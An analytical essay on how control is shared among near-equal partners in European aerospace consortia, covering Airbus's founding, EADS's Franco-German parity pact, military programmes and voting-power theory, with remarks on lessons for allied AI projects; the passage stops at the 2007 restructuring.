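# Airbus and European Defence Consortia: Control among Near-Equal Partners, and What It Suggests for Allied AI Projects

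## The European aircraft consortia and the states behind them

Since the 1960s, European states have built many of their airliners and military aircraft through consortia, which are projects or companies that several states, or their national firms, own, fund and run together. The best known, Airbus, began in 1967 as an agreement between France, West Germany and Britain, and now shares most of the world market for large airliners with Boeing. Other consortia produced the Eurofighter combat aircraft and the A400M military transport. Most have near-equal partners, meaning two or more members of similar weight, none of which can impose a decision or sustain the project alone. These partners have to settle who owns the company, who builds which part, who may sell the aircraft abroad and who makes the final decisions on its design. Governments developing advanced AI together would have to settle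 similar questions.

### Why the states began to share

The maker of an airliner spends heavily for years before the first delivery, and recovers the money only by selling several hundred aircraft. American firms could start on that from a large home market. No European country had one, according to IRSEM's *Les programmes Airbus* (2025), a history by a former finance director of Airbus who makes no secret of his attachment to the company. The American market could support the Boeing 727, the Boeing 737 and the Douglas DC-9 all at once, while in Europe the French Caravelle and the British Trident and BAC 1-11 divided a much smaller number of orders. Boeing could also pay for each new model out of the profits on the last. (Size was no guarantee, however. Douglas came close to bankruptcy waiting to recover what it had spent on two jets, and McDonnell absorbed it in April 1967.)

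In the mid-1960s the United States produced 82 per cent of the non-communist world's aerospace output, Britain 7.4 per cent and France 3.7 per cent, according to figures cited in Lynch and Johnman's *Technological Non-Co-operation*. Britain and France were already spending much of their aerospace money on Concorde, the supersonic airliner they had agreed in 1962 to build together. Their firms nevertheless had several competing plans for a large short-haul aircraft. Airbus's company history lists four of them and concludes that if all had gone ahead, none would have sold enough to cover its costs.

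Developing the aircraft was too expensive for the firms as well. In May 1967 ministers put the cost of developing a joint aircraft at £190 million for the airframe and £60 million for the engine, and two months later they cut the airframe estimate to £130 million. Lynch and Johnman found that the manufacturers expected governments to cover the launch costs, subsidise production and bear the commercial risk. British officials thought the aircraft would need 300 sales to break even and did not believe it would reach that number.

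Each government had its own reasons for sharing. Britain could have built the airframe and engines alone, but it needed partners' money and customers. Its prime minister, Harold Wilson, also hoped that joint technology would help Britain join the European Economic Community, after the French president, Charles de Gaulle, had vetoed its entry in 1963. France had a strong airframe industry and a weak engine industry, and it wanted to lead on the airframe. West Germany wanted to return to an industry it had largely lost. Post-war restrictions had confined its firms to maintenance, subcontracting and building other countries' designs under licence, and IRSEM traces Germany's constant support for the project to this. Jobs mattered in all three countries. Franz Josef Strauss, the German minister who did most for Airbus, had aerospace workers in his Bavarian constituency.

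All three governments spoke of independence from the United States but did not hold to it very strictly. When Boeing and Douglas proposed an "Atlantic Airbus" in June 1966, the Germans welcomed the idea and the French kept it in reserve in case the European talks failed.

### The founding of Airbus

The three governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 26 September 1967. It covered only the definition of the aircraft, and they would decide in 1968 whether to build it. Rolls-Royce would supply the engine, a new design called the RB207, and in return the French state firm Sud Aviation would lead on the airframe. Britain's Hawker Siddeley would contribute the wings. Deutsche Airbus, which the German manufacturers had formed for the purpose, would represent West Germany. The Germans had asked for a single joint company from the start, but the French replied that there was no time to set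 one up if the aircraft was to enter service in 1973.

This bargain lasted about a year. In March 1968 the American firm Lockheed chose another Rolls-Royce engine, the RB211, for its own wide-body airliner, and the French soon suspected that Rolls-Royce was neglecting theirs. In December Sud Aviation unveiled a smaller aircraft, the A300B, and reopened the choice of engine. The German cabinet decided on 5 February 1969 to go ahead, with France alone if necessary. On 25 March the British cabinet decided to stay out unless the terms changed materially. In April the minister of technology, Tony Benn, told Parliament that Britain had set two conditions, an assured market and a European engine, and that neither had been met (Hansard, 1969).

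Historians weigh the causes of Britain's departure somewhat differently. Lynch and Johnman stress doubts about sales and the refusal of the other two governments to guarantee a Rolls-Royce engine. Rookes's *Perfidious Albion?* gives more weight to Britain's economic problems, including a payments deficit, the devaluation of 1967 and the cost of Concorde. Neither account attributes the departure to simple hostility to Europe. Britain also had an outside option, meaning an alternative it could pursue if it left. The British Aircraft Corporation was designing a rival airliner, the BAC 3-11, and the government did not rule out funding it until December 1970.

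Hawker Siddeley stayed on without the British government. It had already done most of the design work on the wing, and the partners doubted that any other firm could take over. West Germany therefore offered to pay 60 per cent of the wing's development costs, and Hawker Siddeley agreed to supply the wings at a fixed price. Lynch and Johnman describe the firm from then on as a subcontractor with no say in decisions. Britain kept a good part of the work after giving up its share of control, which suggests that work and control need to be examined separately.

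France and West Germany signed their own agreement on 29 May 1969, and on 18 December 1970 the firms formed Airbus Industrie. It was a *groupement d'intérêt économique* (economic interest grouping), a type of partnership in French law, and did not have to publish accounts. The members remained independent companies with their own factories, but they pooled capital and agreed not to build competing aircraft. They built the aircraft, while Airbus Industrie coordinated the work and handled sales. As late as June 1994, 60 per cent of its own staff had commercial jobs.

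The Spanish firm CASA bought 4.2 per cent of Airbus in October 1971. That left Deutsche Airbus and Aérospatiale, the state firm that had absorbed Sud Aviation, with 47.9 per cent each. Sales were poor at first, and by November 1974 airlines had placed only 19 firm orders. Sales began to improve in April 1978, when the American carrier Eastern Airlines ordered 23 aircraft.

Britain returned on 1 January 1979, when British Aerospace, the state company that had taken in Hawker Siddeley, joined with 20 per cent. According to Airways' *12/18/1970*, the French and German shares fell to 37.9 per cent each. Hansard (1978) records that major decisions of the supervisory board would now need more than 80 per cent of the vote instead of 75. If votes followed shares, this change allowed Britain to block them. France and Germany together held 75.8 per cent, just enough under the old rule, but under the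 new one they fell short even with Spain, because the three held exactly 80 per cent.

The one exception was for decisions on developing the existing A300 models where these competed with aircraft that had British engines. The old threshold stayed in force for these decisions until August 1981 at the latest, so France and Germany could still decide by themselves on the subject where British interests were most likely to diverge from those of the other members.

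### From grouping to company

The grouping lasted until the turn of the century. On 10 July 2000 France's Aérospatiale-Matra, Germany's DASA and Spain's CASA merged into a single listed company, the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS), with France and Germany as equal owners. British Aerospace, by then BAE Systems, stayed outside the merger but kept its 20 per cent of the airliner business. According to Airbus (2025), the airliner business changed from a consortium into a subsidiary company in 2001, EADS bought out BAE's share in 2006, and the parent took the name Airbus Group in 2014 and shortened it to Airbus in 2017. It now employs more than 150,000 people and had revenues of €69 billion in 2024.

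National firms in a consortium bargain as separate partners, each with its own accounts. Once they merge into one company, the bargaining continues among shareholders, on the board and over the choice of sites.

### Four military programmes

The Eurofighter Typhoon is a twin-engine combat aircraft that Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain develop and build together. France took part in the early talks but left in 1985 to build its own fighter, the Rafale. The other governments agreed on full development in 1988, and their air forces began receiving the aircraft in 2003.

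The A400M is a four-engine propeller transport for military use that Airbus assembles in Seville. Seven states ordered 180 of them in a single contract in 2003. France received the first in 2013, several years late.

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was meant to replace the Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters. France and Germany launched it in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. The plan combined a new fighter with drones and a secure network, the "combat cloud". *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) puts the cost at €100 billion. In June 2026 the French and German leaders abandoned the fighter after Airbus and the French firm Dassault failed to agree on how to build it. Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026) quotes a German official who said the network would continue as a European system.

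Britain, Italy and Japan announced their counterpart, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in December 2022. The builder is Edgewing, a joint venture of BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese industrial company. Edgewing received a £4.6 billion development contract in July 2026 (Kington 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). By October it had opened an engineering site in Turin, and sites in Britain and Japan are to follow (West 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*).

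| Programme | Members | Start | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus airliners | France, Germany, Spain; Britain 1967–69 and 1979–2006 | 1967 | One listed company since 2000 |
| Eurofighter | Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain | 1988 (full development) | In service and in production |
| A400M | Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain, Turkey | 2003 (joint order) | In service and in production |
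| FCAS | France, Germany, Spain | 2017 | No joint fighter since June 2026; the network is to continue |
| GCAP | Britain, Italy, Japan | 2022 | In development, due in service in 2035 |

### Governments, agencies and firms

Orders and money in the military programmes pass through three layers. The governments agree on what the aircraft must do, provide the funds and say how many they will take. A joint agency then buys on their behalf, so the firms deal with one customer. The firms design and build the aircraft.

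The agency for the Eurofighter is NETMA, the NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency. (The Tornado is an older British, German and Italian combat aircraft.) NATO provides the legal framework, but the partner states direct the agency. NETMA places its contracts for the aircraft with Eurofighter GmbH, which passes the work to its owners, BAE Systems, Leonardo and the German and Spanish arms of Airbus.

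OCCAR, the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation, manages the A400M programme. Britain, France, Germany and Italy set up the Bonn-based organisation in 1996, and Belgium and Spain joined later. It runs weapons programmes for whichever states take part in each, so Turkey and Luxembourg could order the A400M through it without being members. In both agencies, staff negotiate and supervise contracts, while national representatives on the boards make the large decisions about money, numbers and requirements.

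The middle layer differs in other programmes. In FCAS, the French defence procurement agency placed the main contracts for all three states. GCAP has its own new treaty organisation, based in Britain. Airbus airliners fit the scheme least well because their customers are airlines. Governments lent money to develop the airliners and supervised the project through committees of officials.

Much of the bargaining between the layers concerns the choice of prime contractor and the division of workshare. The prime contractor is the firm that signs the main contract, takes responsibility for the whole aircraft and subcontracts parts of the job. Aviation Week's *Edgewing Secures $6B Contract To Advance GCAP Development* (2026) identifies Edgewing as the prime contractor for GCAP. Workshare is the portion of development or production that goes to each country's industry. *Die Europäisierung des EADS-Konzerns*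 (Behrens and Clouet, 2009) describes an Airbus grouping in which each country contributed its industry and public funding and received a fitting share of the jobs and factories in return.

The remaining role is that of state shareholder, a government that holds shares in the firm itself. When EADS began, the French state held 15 per cent and a Spanish state holding company 6 per cent, while the main German shareholder was the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. Behrens and Clouet point out that a government without shares still has influence, because it places orders and provides development loans. A state can also hold shares in a firm that represents other countries. Airbus represented Germany and Spain in the FCAS dispute with Dassault, although the French state was one of its shareholders.

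*Introduction. Birth and Affirmation of the Airbus Group (1960s-1980s)*, a scholarly overview, calls Airbus the first successful international programme in which no industrial partner had dominant power. That seems right for each firm individually, but two firms could still dominate together, and between 1971 and 1978 the French and German members held 95.8 per cent of the grouping. Sharing control among near-equal partners may lead to dilution, where no member or fixed pair of members can decide without persuading others; deadlock, where members block each other and no decision comes in time to matter; or hidden bilateral dominance, where two members settle things between themselves and the others ratify the result.

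## What controlling a consortium means

A member controls a consortium to the extent that it can get the decisions it wants and block the ones it does not want. Members often have one of these abilities without the other. For example, several members may each be able to block a project that none of them could push through alone. Votes are one source of control, but a government with few votes may still get its way because it funds the project or because the only factory that can make a vital part is in its country.

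### The means of control

Shares usually carry votes, which let a member help pass or block board decisions, such as those on budgets, new models, mergers and the choice of chief executive. How much control a share gives depends on what the owners have agreed. In its early years EADS owned 46 per cent of Dassault Aviation, the maker of the Rafale, but had no direct control over it, according to FlightGlobal. Within EADS, the French and German sides had parity, an agreed rule that two members hold equal shares, votes or posts. But if an outsider acquired more than 10 per cent of EADS, the French government alone could veto decisions on the ballistic missile business and had an option to buy it.

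Senior posts matter because boards meet rarely and see only what executives bring them. A chief executive or programme head decides which proposals reach the board and when, and settles questions too small for the board. The member that nominated this person may learn of problems early and have its case heard sympathetically. It cannot count on either advantage, because the executive may come to put the company's interests before the country's.

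The location of the headquarters affects which officials the managers deal with every week and which country's senior staff find it easiest to work there. The legal seat can be elsewhere, and the founders of EADS put theirs in the Netherlands as neutral territory. Plants give the host government jobs to defend, and leverage over the other partners if no other site can do the same work. Moving an aircraft factory is slow and expensive, so this leverage can outlast a change of owners.

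Workshare brings a firm jobs first and skills over time. A firm that has designed one wing is likely to design the next. Hawker Siddeley had no vote after 1969, but its skill with the Airbus wing gave it bargaining power.

Design authority is the right to make the final technical decisions on a product, and a lead contractor usually holds it. The firm that holds it settles disputes over weight, layout and equipment, and so indirectly decides whose components will fit. A partner with as many shares and as much work may still have to build to that firm's drawings.

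Governments also control consortia through money. They can attach conditions to a loan, hold back the funds for the next phase or cut their orders, which raises the cost of each aircraft for everyone else. A state can also block an export that all its partners want by refusing to license parts made on its territory, but its consent alone cannot secure a sale.

Finally, a member can threaten to leave. The strength of this threat depends on the member's outside option, which for France in the Eurofighter talks was to build the Rafale alone. The other members must also believe the threat and have something to lose if the member leaves. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) observes that Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher both won significant changes in the European Community by threatening to leave, while the same threat would carry little weight from a country known to depend on membership.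 A country's outside option weakens every year after it closes its own design office to join a consortium, and improves when it learns a new skill from its partners.

Members trade these means of control against each other. In the original Airbus bargain of 1967, Britain got the engine and France got the lead on the airframe. Equal shares or a lopsided workshare are therefore poor evidence of how control is divided until one knows what each member received in exchange.

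### Recognising dilution, deadlock and bilateral dominance

Control is easiest to see in decisions on which the members began with different preferences. If everyone wanted the same engine, we can't tell from a unanimous vote for it who was in control. For contested decisions, we can usually observe who made the proposal, who could block it, whose preference prevailed, and where the members struck the deal.

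| | Dilution | Deadlock | Hidden bilateral dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Several members, each with some success | At least two members, with rival proposals | The pair, jointly or after consulting each other |
| Who can block | Varies with the rule, but objections usually lead to changes | At least two members, each of which uses the power | Either of the pair; objections from the others change little |
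| Whose preference prevails | Different members' on different issues, and each large member sometimes loses | Nobody's new proposal; the old arrangement continues or the project lapses | The pair's common position, even where a third member wanted something else |
| Where they strike the deal | In the common board or committee | Nowhere before the deadline | In talks between the two, before the common meeting |

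Control is diluted only if no fixed pair of members can decide alone. Two members may outvote a third on a given day, and control is still diluted if a different pair can win the next vote, but not if the same two always win.

A consortium is deadlocked if it fails to decide before its members lose what they were deciding about, because a contract runs out, a design team disperses or an air force has to buy something else. Slowness alone is not enough, since consortia are slow and a decision that takes three years may still be a good one.

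Hidden bilateral dominance is the hardest to establish, since the formal record may show only agreement. The best evidence is a decision on which a third member openly wanted something different, had the formal right to resist, and accepted a text the other two had already written. Even this can understate the pair's influence, because a member that expects to lose may never make its proposal, leaving no disagreement on record.

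Outcomes in a consortium can also differ by subject. Two members may run it comfortably while they agree, then bring it to a halt when they disagree.

### One board under three voting rules

Suppose a board has nine seats, with four for each of two large members and one for a small member. (The partnership that held the founders' shares in EADS had a board like this.) Each member's directors vote together. How much influence does the small member have?

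The usual measure of control is voting power, meaning how often a member's vote can turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace the method to L. S. Penrose, who published it in 1946, and to the American jurist John Banzhaf, who independently reinvented it in 1965. With *n* members there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of yes and no votes, so three members give eight. A member is decisive in a pattern if changing its vote alone would change the result. Penrose's measure is the fraction of all patterns in which the member is decisive. The Banzhaf index divides that fraction by the sum of all members' fractions, so that the members' figures add up to one.

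Suppose first that a decision takes five votes. The two large members have four votes each and the small member has one, so any two members can win. Each member is therefore decisive whenever the other two disagree, which happens in half of the voting patterns. All three score 1/2, despite their unequal votes.

If the requirement rises to six, seven or eight votes, a large member and the small one cannot pass a proposal together, because they have only five. A proposal then passes exactly when both large members support it, so the small member is never decisive. Each large member is decisive whenever the other votes yes, which again gives 1/2.

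If a decision requires all nine votes, each of the three members has a veto. A member's vote decides the outcome only when both of the others vote yes, which is one of the four ways those two can vote.

| Votes required | Who must agree | Patterns that pass, out of 8 | Penrose measure (large, large, small) | Banzhaf index (large, large, small) | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two members | 4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Dilution |
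| 6, 7 or 8 | Both large members | 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Bilateral dominance |
| 9 | All three | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Deadlock |

The Banzhaf index measures the members' power relative to each other, and it is the same whether a decision needs five votes or all nine. Felsenthal and Machover therefore warn against using it to compare rules. On the Penrose measure, each member has half as much power when all nine votes are needed, and the number of voting patterns that pass a proposal falls from four to one. Vetoes can nearly immobilise a body, as Coleman calculated for the original structure of the United Nations Security Council in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*.

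In the middle row, both large members have a veto, and neither can get around the other by winning over the small member. They dominate the board when they agree, but when they disagree they can deadlock, just as two partners could with no third member. Anyone can work out their dominance from the statutes.

Felsenthal and Machover use a thought experiment to express these fractions in money. An outsider will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails. The outsider knows the voting rule but nothing about the members' intentions, and one member offers to sell its vote. The outsider should pay at most the member's Penrose score in millions of pounds. The small member's vote is worth up to £500,000 when five votes are enough, and nothing when six are required.

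Something like the middle row happened in practice. Between 1958 and 1972, the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Decisions on a proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that other decisions also required the support of four of the six states. This rule gave Luxembourg some power, because the three largest countries had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth country.

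A large share of the votes can also be a misleading guide to a member's control. Under a simple majority rule, a member with 52 per cent of the votes, a figure that appears in one proposal for an allied AI project, can pass any decision on its own, but under a two-thirds rule it can only block decisions on its own.

Members can also shift power without changing the voting rule. If the two large members in the example promise always to vote together, they have eight votes on every question. The small member's power under the five-vote rule then drops from 1/2 to zero, though the statutes still describe a board on which any two can win. This is a clear case of hidden bilateral dominance. Gelman's *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that voters can raise their own power by forming a coalition while average power across the electorate falls. Small members can also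 form blocs. If Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had settled their position by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes together, Luxembourg would have had as much power as either of the other two.

The calculation treats every pattern of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. Felsenthal and Machover defend this assumption by arguing that the method should capture only what the rule itself gives each member, much as equality before the law is formal and does not make people equally successful. Actual influence also depends on diplomacy, political weight, and how much each member cares about the question. The calculation also leaves out money, expertise, outside options, and who drafted the proposal. A small member with a score of zero could still stop production if it had the only plant that made the wings. Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner,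 brokered the compromise that ended a French boycott of the Council in the mid-1960s, and no voting index would have measured that influence. The calculation is most useful for showing what a rule makes possible, and the record of contested decisions is needed to show how members used it.

### Why equal partners get stuck

Scharpf developed his theory of the joint-decision trap to explain why the European Community was disappointing nearly everyone by the 1980s yet showed no sign of breaking up. He had seen the same pattern in programmes that West Germany's federal government ran together with the Länder, its constituent states. In both cases, central decisions depended directly on the agreement of the member governments, and that agreement had to be unanimous or nearly so.

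Requiring unanimity does little harm in a single deal, because a party that would lose from the deal can refuse and go on as before. In a continuing arrangement that is hard to leave, the existing joint policy stays in force unless everyone agrees to change it, so one member that likes the policy can preserve it however badly it suits new circumstances. Scharpf's main example is European farm policy. France wanted access to the German market for its cheaper produce, and West Germany wanted to protect its farmers' high prices. The compromise opened the market and kept prices near the German level. At those prices, farmers produced more than anyone could sell, and the cost of the guarantees rose from about 6 billion European currency units in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. The policy largely reflected the interests of these two members, but it was very hard to undo because every member had to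 agree.

Members can escape if they treat the matter as a common problem and keep who gets what separate from what works best. Scharpf thought this style of decision-making fragile because governments tend to slide back into bargaining, where each compares any offer with what it already has. In the German programmes, when the Länder could not all benefit equally, the relative losers still had to receive at least their past share in absolute terms. In an aircraft programme, the corresponding minimum would be a firm's existing workshare, even after a redesign had made it inefficient.

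Scharpf's joint-decision trap probably fits an aircraft in production, with factories running and orders placed, better than one still being designed. States do leave aircraft consortia, as Britain left Airbus and France left the Eurofighter talks, both before full development began. Scharpf himself excluded arrangements that are very easy to leave. He listed joint ventures and military alliances as possible cases, but suggested that business consortia might fall outside the theory where the members' interests complement each other. When talks fail, a farm policy continues by default, but a development programme usually stops unless governments sign for the next phase. The theory would predict a poor compromise that nobody can end, but the Franco-German fighter ended in 2026 without a compromise.

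The other theory comes from economics and concerns hold-up, which means using partners' sunk investment to extract better terms from them after the project has begun. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term contract for coal, but no contract can cover everything. Ten years later, the plant needs low-ash coal, which costs the mine more to produce, and the contract allows either high-ash or low-ash coal. The mine can demand a high price for switching, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. A cautious power company foresees this and builds at an equal distance from several mines, even though it will pay more for transport every year.

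This can happen only if the contract leaves something important open and one side has made an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship. That side must also lack a good alternative, and some part of its investment must be impossible to write into the contract, since otherwise the parties could agree on compensation in advance.

Hart argues that the owner of an asset holds the "residual control right", the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The power company can protect itself by buying the mine, but the mine's manager then needs permission to try a new idea and may lose part of the gain from it. Buying the mine also fails to protect the company if nobody can replace the manager, who can then demand better terms just as an owner can. Hawker Siddeley's engineers were in a rather similar position in 1969.

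In a consortium, design authority is much like a residual control right, because its holder decides the technical questions that the contract did not foresee. Near-equal partners have good reason to fight over it because neither can easily buy the other out. If the partners are in a joint-decision trap, the old division of work should survive the fight, but if one is holding up the other, the terms should move towards the partner with the better outside option.

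Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a serious objection to the theory of hold-up in 1999, showing that a clever contract could make ownership unnecessary. The mine's manager announces the cost of producing the coal, and the power company may accept the figure or challenge it. If the company challenges it, the manager pays a large fine and may then choose to supply coal at a price halfway between the two sides' figures. If the manager agrees to supply, the announced cost must have been too high, and the company receives the fine. If the manager declines, the company pays a fine of its own. Both sides therefore do best by being honest, so the contract can rely on the true cost. Hart accepts the logic but knows of no one who has used such a scheme, and he concluded that the parties to contracts are not fully rational. According to VoxEU, nearly all of his recent work sets aside the theory of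 residual control rights.

The standard model has another weakness that may matter more for consortia. It does not explain why talks collapse, which Hart regards as a significant limitation. In the model, both sides know all the relevant facts by the time they renegotiate, and they always reach an efficient deal unless one of them is short of money. The harm comes from the investments they were too wary to make beforehand. This can explain why a state insists on keeping its own design team, or why a partner's terms get worse once the money is spent. To explain deadlock as well as hold-up, one has to add another assumption, such as that each partner overestimates how badly the other needs the aircraft.

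## France and Germany as equal owners of Airbus

France, Germany and Spain created EADS, later renamed Airbus, in 2000. A contract made its French and German owners equal, so neither side could make an important decision without the other's agreement. In 2013 the three governments replaced the contract with smaller shareholdings and a board on which none of them has a veto.

### The bargain of 1999

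Dominique Strauss-Kahn, who negotiated the contract as French finance minister, explained its origins to a parliamentary committee in October 2007, in testimony printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 18* (2007). He thought the old Airbus grouping, run by four partners, could no longer make real progress. He also thought the Germans and the British were more comfortable with each other than with the French state, and feared they would combine without France. His government wanted a merger that preserved France's weight in the industry and kept Toulouse as the main Airbus site.

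He had some reason to worry. In late 1998, British Aerospace broke off merger talks with DASA, DaimlerChrysler's aerospace subsidiary, to buy the British defence business GEC-Marconi. DASA agreed in June 1999 to merge with Spain's CASA, FlightGlobal reports, and four months later it announced a merger with Aérospatiale-Matra.

The hardest point was whether the French state would remain a shareholder. Jean-Luc Lagardère, whose group had merged its Matra defence business into Aérospatiale, proposed that the state sell its stake and leave him to join forces with DASA. The prime minister, Lionel Jospin, wanted the state to keep a stake, and the Germans objected strongly. Jürgen Schrempp, the head of DaimlerChrysler, had bad memories of his company's venture with the Dutch aircraft maker Fokker, and the Germans expected the French government to intervene over every factory closure. Strauss-Kahn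 met Schrempp repeatedly in July and August 1999.

The French and German sides settled on equality. The French state accepted a 15 per cent ceiling on its stake in EADS and agreed to have no representatives in the company, but it kept a veto over the largest decisions. DaimlerChrysler received a put option, the right to sell its stake to the French side if that veto ever paralysed EADS. Strauss-Kahn told the deputies that the outcome favoured France. He expected the private owners to lose interest over time while the state stayed, and he said the whole company would become French if the Germans ever used their option.

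He was defending his own work to a sceptical committee. Gilles Carrez, its general rapporteur, replied that earlier witnesses had given the impression that the state was powerless and did not know what was happening inside EADS. The head of the agency that manages the state's shareholdings had told the committee that it could not monitor the company. The voting rules largely explain how a minister could believe he had secured dominance while the officials who inherited his contract felt helpless.

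### How the owners voted

EADS's *Registration Document 2010* (2011) sets out the rules as they stood at the end of 2010. Decisions passed through three layers.

Sogeade, at the bottom, was a French holding company in which the state and Lagardère pooled their shares. By then the state owned two thirds of it and Lagardère one third, but each still named four of the eight directors on the board that ran it. Most decisions took a simple majority. Six votes were needed for purchases or sales worth more than €500 million, strategic alliances, certain large issues of new shares, and any disposal of the ballistic missile business. If the state's directors voted against one of these and it got fewer than six votes, Sogeade's representatives in the next layer had to vote against it too.

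The next layer was the partnership between Sogeade, DASA and SEPI, the Spanish state's holding company. All three pledged their shares to a Dutch company, EADS Participations, which alone could vote them. In 2004 its board had four French directors, four German directors and one Spanish director. By 2010 it had two French, two German and one Spanish. Every decision needed at least four votes, including those of all the French and German directors.

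Spain therefore had no voting power, like any small member whose larger partners must both agree. The board could meet without the Spanish director, because its quorum was one director from Sogeade and one from Daimler. If the earlier board of nine had decided by a bare majority, Spain and one large partner could have outvoted the other, which is hard to reconcile with the equality that Strauss-Kahn and Schrempp had negotiated.

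The last layer was the shareholders' meeting of EADS, where most resolutions needed a simple majority. At the end of 2010 the French and German blocks each had 22.55 per cent of the votes, or 45.1 per cent together. Spain's 5.49 per cent brought the partnership to 50.59 per cent, which gave it control of EADS, although Spain had no say in how the partnership used Spain's shares.

Spain did get a board seat with its shares, because the contract guaranteed it one. The Russian state bank Vneshtorgbank bought 5.04 per cent of EADS in September 2006, almost as much as Spain held, but never got a seat.

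The French state's veto was binding only on takeovers and alliances, where Sogeade's representatives in the partnership had to follow a negative vote. On other matters, including the choice of chairman and chief executive and the launch of an expensive new aircraft, Sogeade's board only gave an opinion, which the representatives were free to ignore. None of these rights entitled the state to regular information about production. The French Senate report *Rapport d'information sur la situation d'EADS et ses perspectives d'évolution* (Le Grand and Ries, 2007) concluded that the pact gave the state no right to oversee the company's strategic direction. Strauss-Kahn's claim of dominance is therefore accurate about the state's power to stop a merger, but the officials' complaint is accurate about nearly everything else.

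The requirement for six votes out of eight also gave Lagardère's directors a veto, even after the group had cut its stake in EADS to 7.5 per cent. According to Mediapart, Lagardère used it to block the purchase of a small American defence company that management and all the other directors supported. The French state, Lagardère and Daimler could therefore each stop a large transaction, although the contract appeared to balance only two countries.

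Under the contract's put option, if the French state's veto on a strategic decision caused a deadlock, Daimler could make Sogeade buy all of Daimler's EADS shares at an average of the market price. The state had to weigh that cost before using its veto. Scharpf's joint-decision trap depends on members finding it hard to leave, but this clause let Daimler leave at a fair price. The French side had no matching right to sell to Daimler. Daimler never used the option.

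### Two chairmen and two chief executives

The founders applied the same balance to the top posts. In 2003 the chairmen were Arnaud Lagardère and Manfred Bischoff of DaimlerChrysler, and a press release from Lagardère (2003) lists Philippe Camus and Rainer Hertrich as the two executive heads beneath them. Two years later, the eleven directors proposed to shareholders in EADS's *Information Notice 2005* (2005) were five Frenchmen, five Germans and a Spaniard. Bodo Uebber of Daimler, a later chairman, told FlightGlobal that the merger would have failed without such a balance. His claim is plausible, given how strongly the Germans had objected to the French state. But it explains only why the founders needed parity to get started, and running an aircraft programme may require something else.

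The first serious challenge came from Noël Forgeard, the French head of Airbus, who wanted to run EADS alone. The French president, Jacques Chirac, supported having a single French chief executive, but DaimlerChrysler vetoed this in November 2004 (Mackintosh and Odell, *Financial Times*, 2004). The main shareholders agreed to keep two chief executives when the existing terms ended the following summer. Forgeard became one of them, alongside the German Tom Enders, and another German, Gustav Humbert, took over Airbus.

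This is good evidence of parity, because the two sides openly wanted different things and a head of state could not get his way against a carmaker. It also shows how a mutual veto favors the existing arrangement, which survived here because it was the only one both sides had already accepted.

### The crisis of 2006

In April 2006 DaimlerChrysler and Lagardère announced that they would each cut their stake in EADS by 7.5 per cent in simultaneous transactions. EADS (2006) welcomed this as a way of putting more shares on the market. Two months later Airbus disclosed long delays to its largest airliner, the A380, whose wiring did not fit. On 2 July the EADS board accepted the resignations of Forgeard and Humbert, one French and one German. EADS (2006) announced that Christian Streiff, an executive from the French industrial group Saint-Gobain, would run Airbus. Louis Gallois, the head of the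 French railways, replaced Forgeard alongside Enders.

Operating profit fell from €2.8 billion in 2005 to €0.4 billion in 2006. Le Grand and Ries traced two structural weaknesses to the way the founders had set up EADS: a rigid shareholding and the lack of coherent management. They argued that the second had made the A380's technical problems worse, but they did not blame the delays on paired leadership alone. They also attributed the poor results partly to the weak dollar and the cost of a new model, the A350. The shareholders still replaced the leadership within weeks of the bad news, so parity did not prevent them from acting quickly when both had an interest in doing so.

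Britain gave up its share of Airbus in the same year, 2006, when BAE Systems sold its 20 per cent stake to EADS for €2.75 billion. BAE had kept that stake when the other partners merged. In the old consortium it could side with the French against the Germans, or the reverse. After 2001 EADS held the other 80 per cent as a single block and could outvote BAE on any question that shareholders settled by majority. The British factories went on making the wings after the sale, just as Hawker Siddeley had after the government withdrew in 1969.

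DaimlerChrysler, meanwhile, wanted to sell another 7.5 per cent of EADS. IndustryWeek's *DaimlerChrysler Stake In EADS Must Remain German* reports that a German government spokesman insisted the shares stay "in the German sphere" and parity with France continue. Daimler's solution in February 2007 was to place its whole 22.5 per cent of EADS in a new company and sell a third of that company to a consortium of German private and public investors, later known as Dedalus. Daimler's economic interest fell to 15 per cent, but it still cast the votes for the full 22.5 per cent.

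Parity did not strictly require any of this. Lagardère delivered its shares to investors in three instalments, so at the end of 2008 the French block had 25.1 per cent of the votes in EADS and the German block 22.6. The two sides were still equal in the partnership, because its rules were based on the number of directors, not shares. Daimler could have kept its seats and its veto with 15 per cent. The German government seems to have wanted German ownership for its own sake, or as insurance in case Daimler left altogether.

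### The deal of July 2007

Nicolas Sarkozy became president of France in May 2007 and soon made clear he wanted to end the power-sharing pact. A few days before Sarkozy met the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, in Toulouse, Mallinder (2007) wrote in *European Voice* that the pact had hindered decisions, and expected the talks to be acrimonious. The private shareholders had already prepared a plan.

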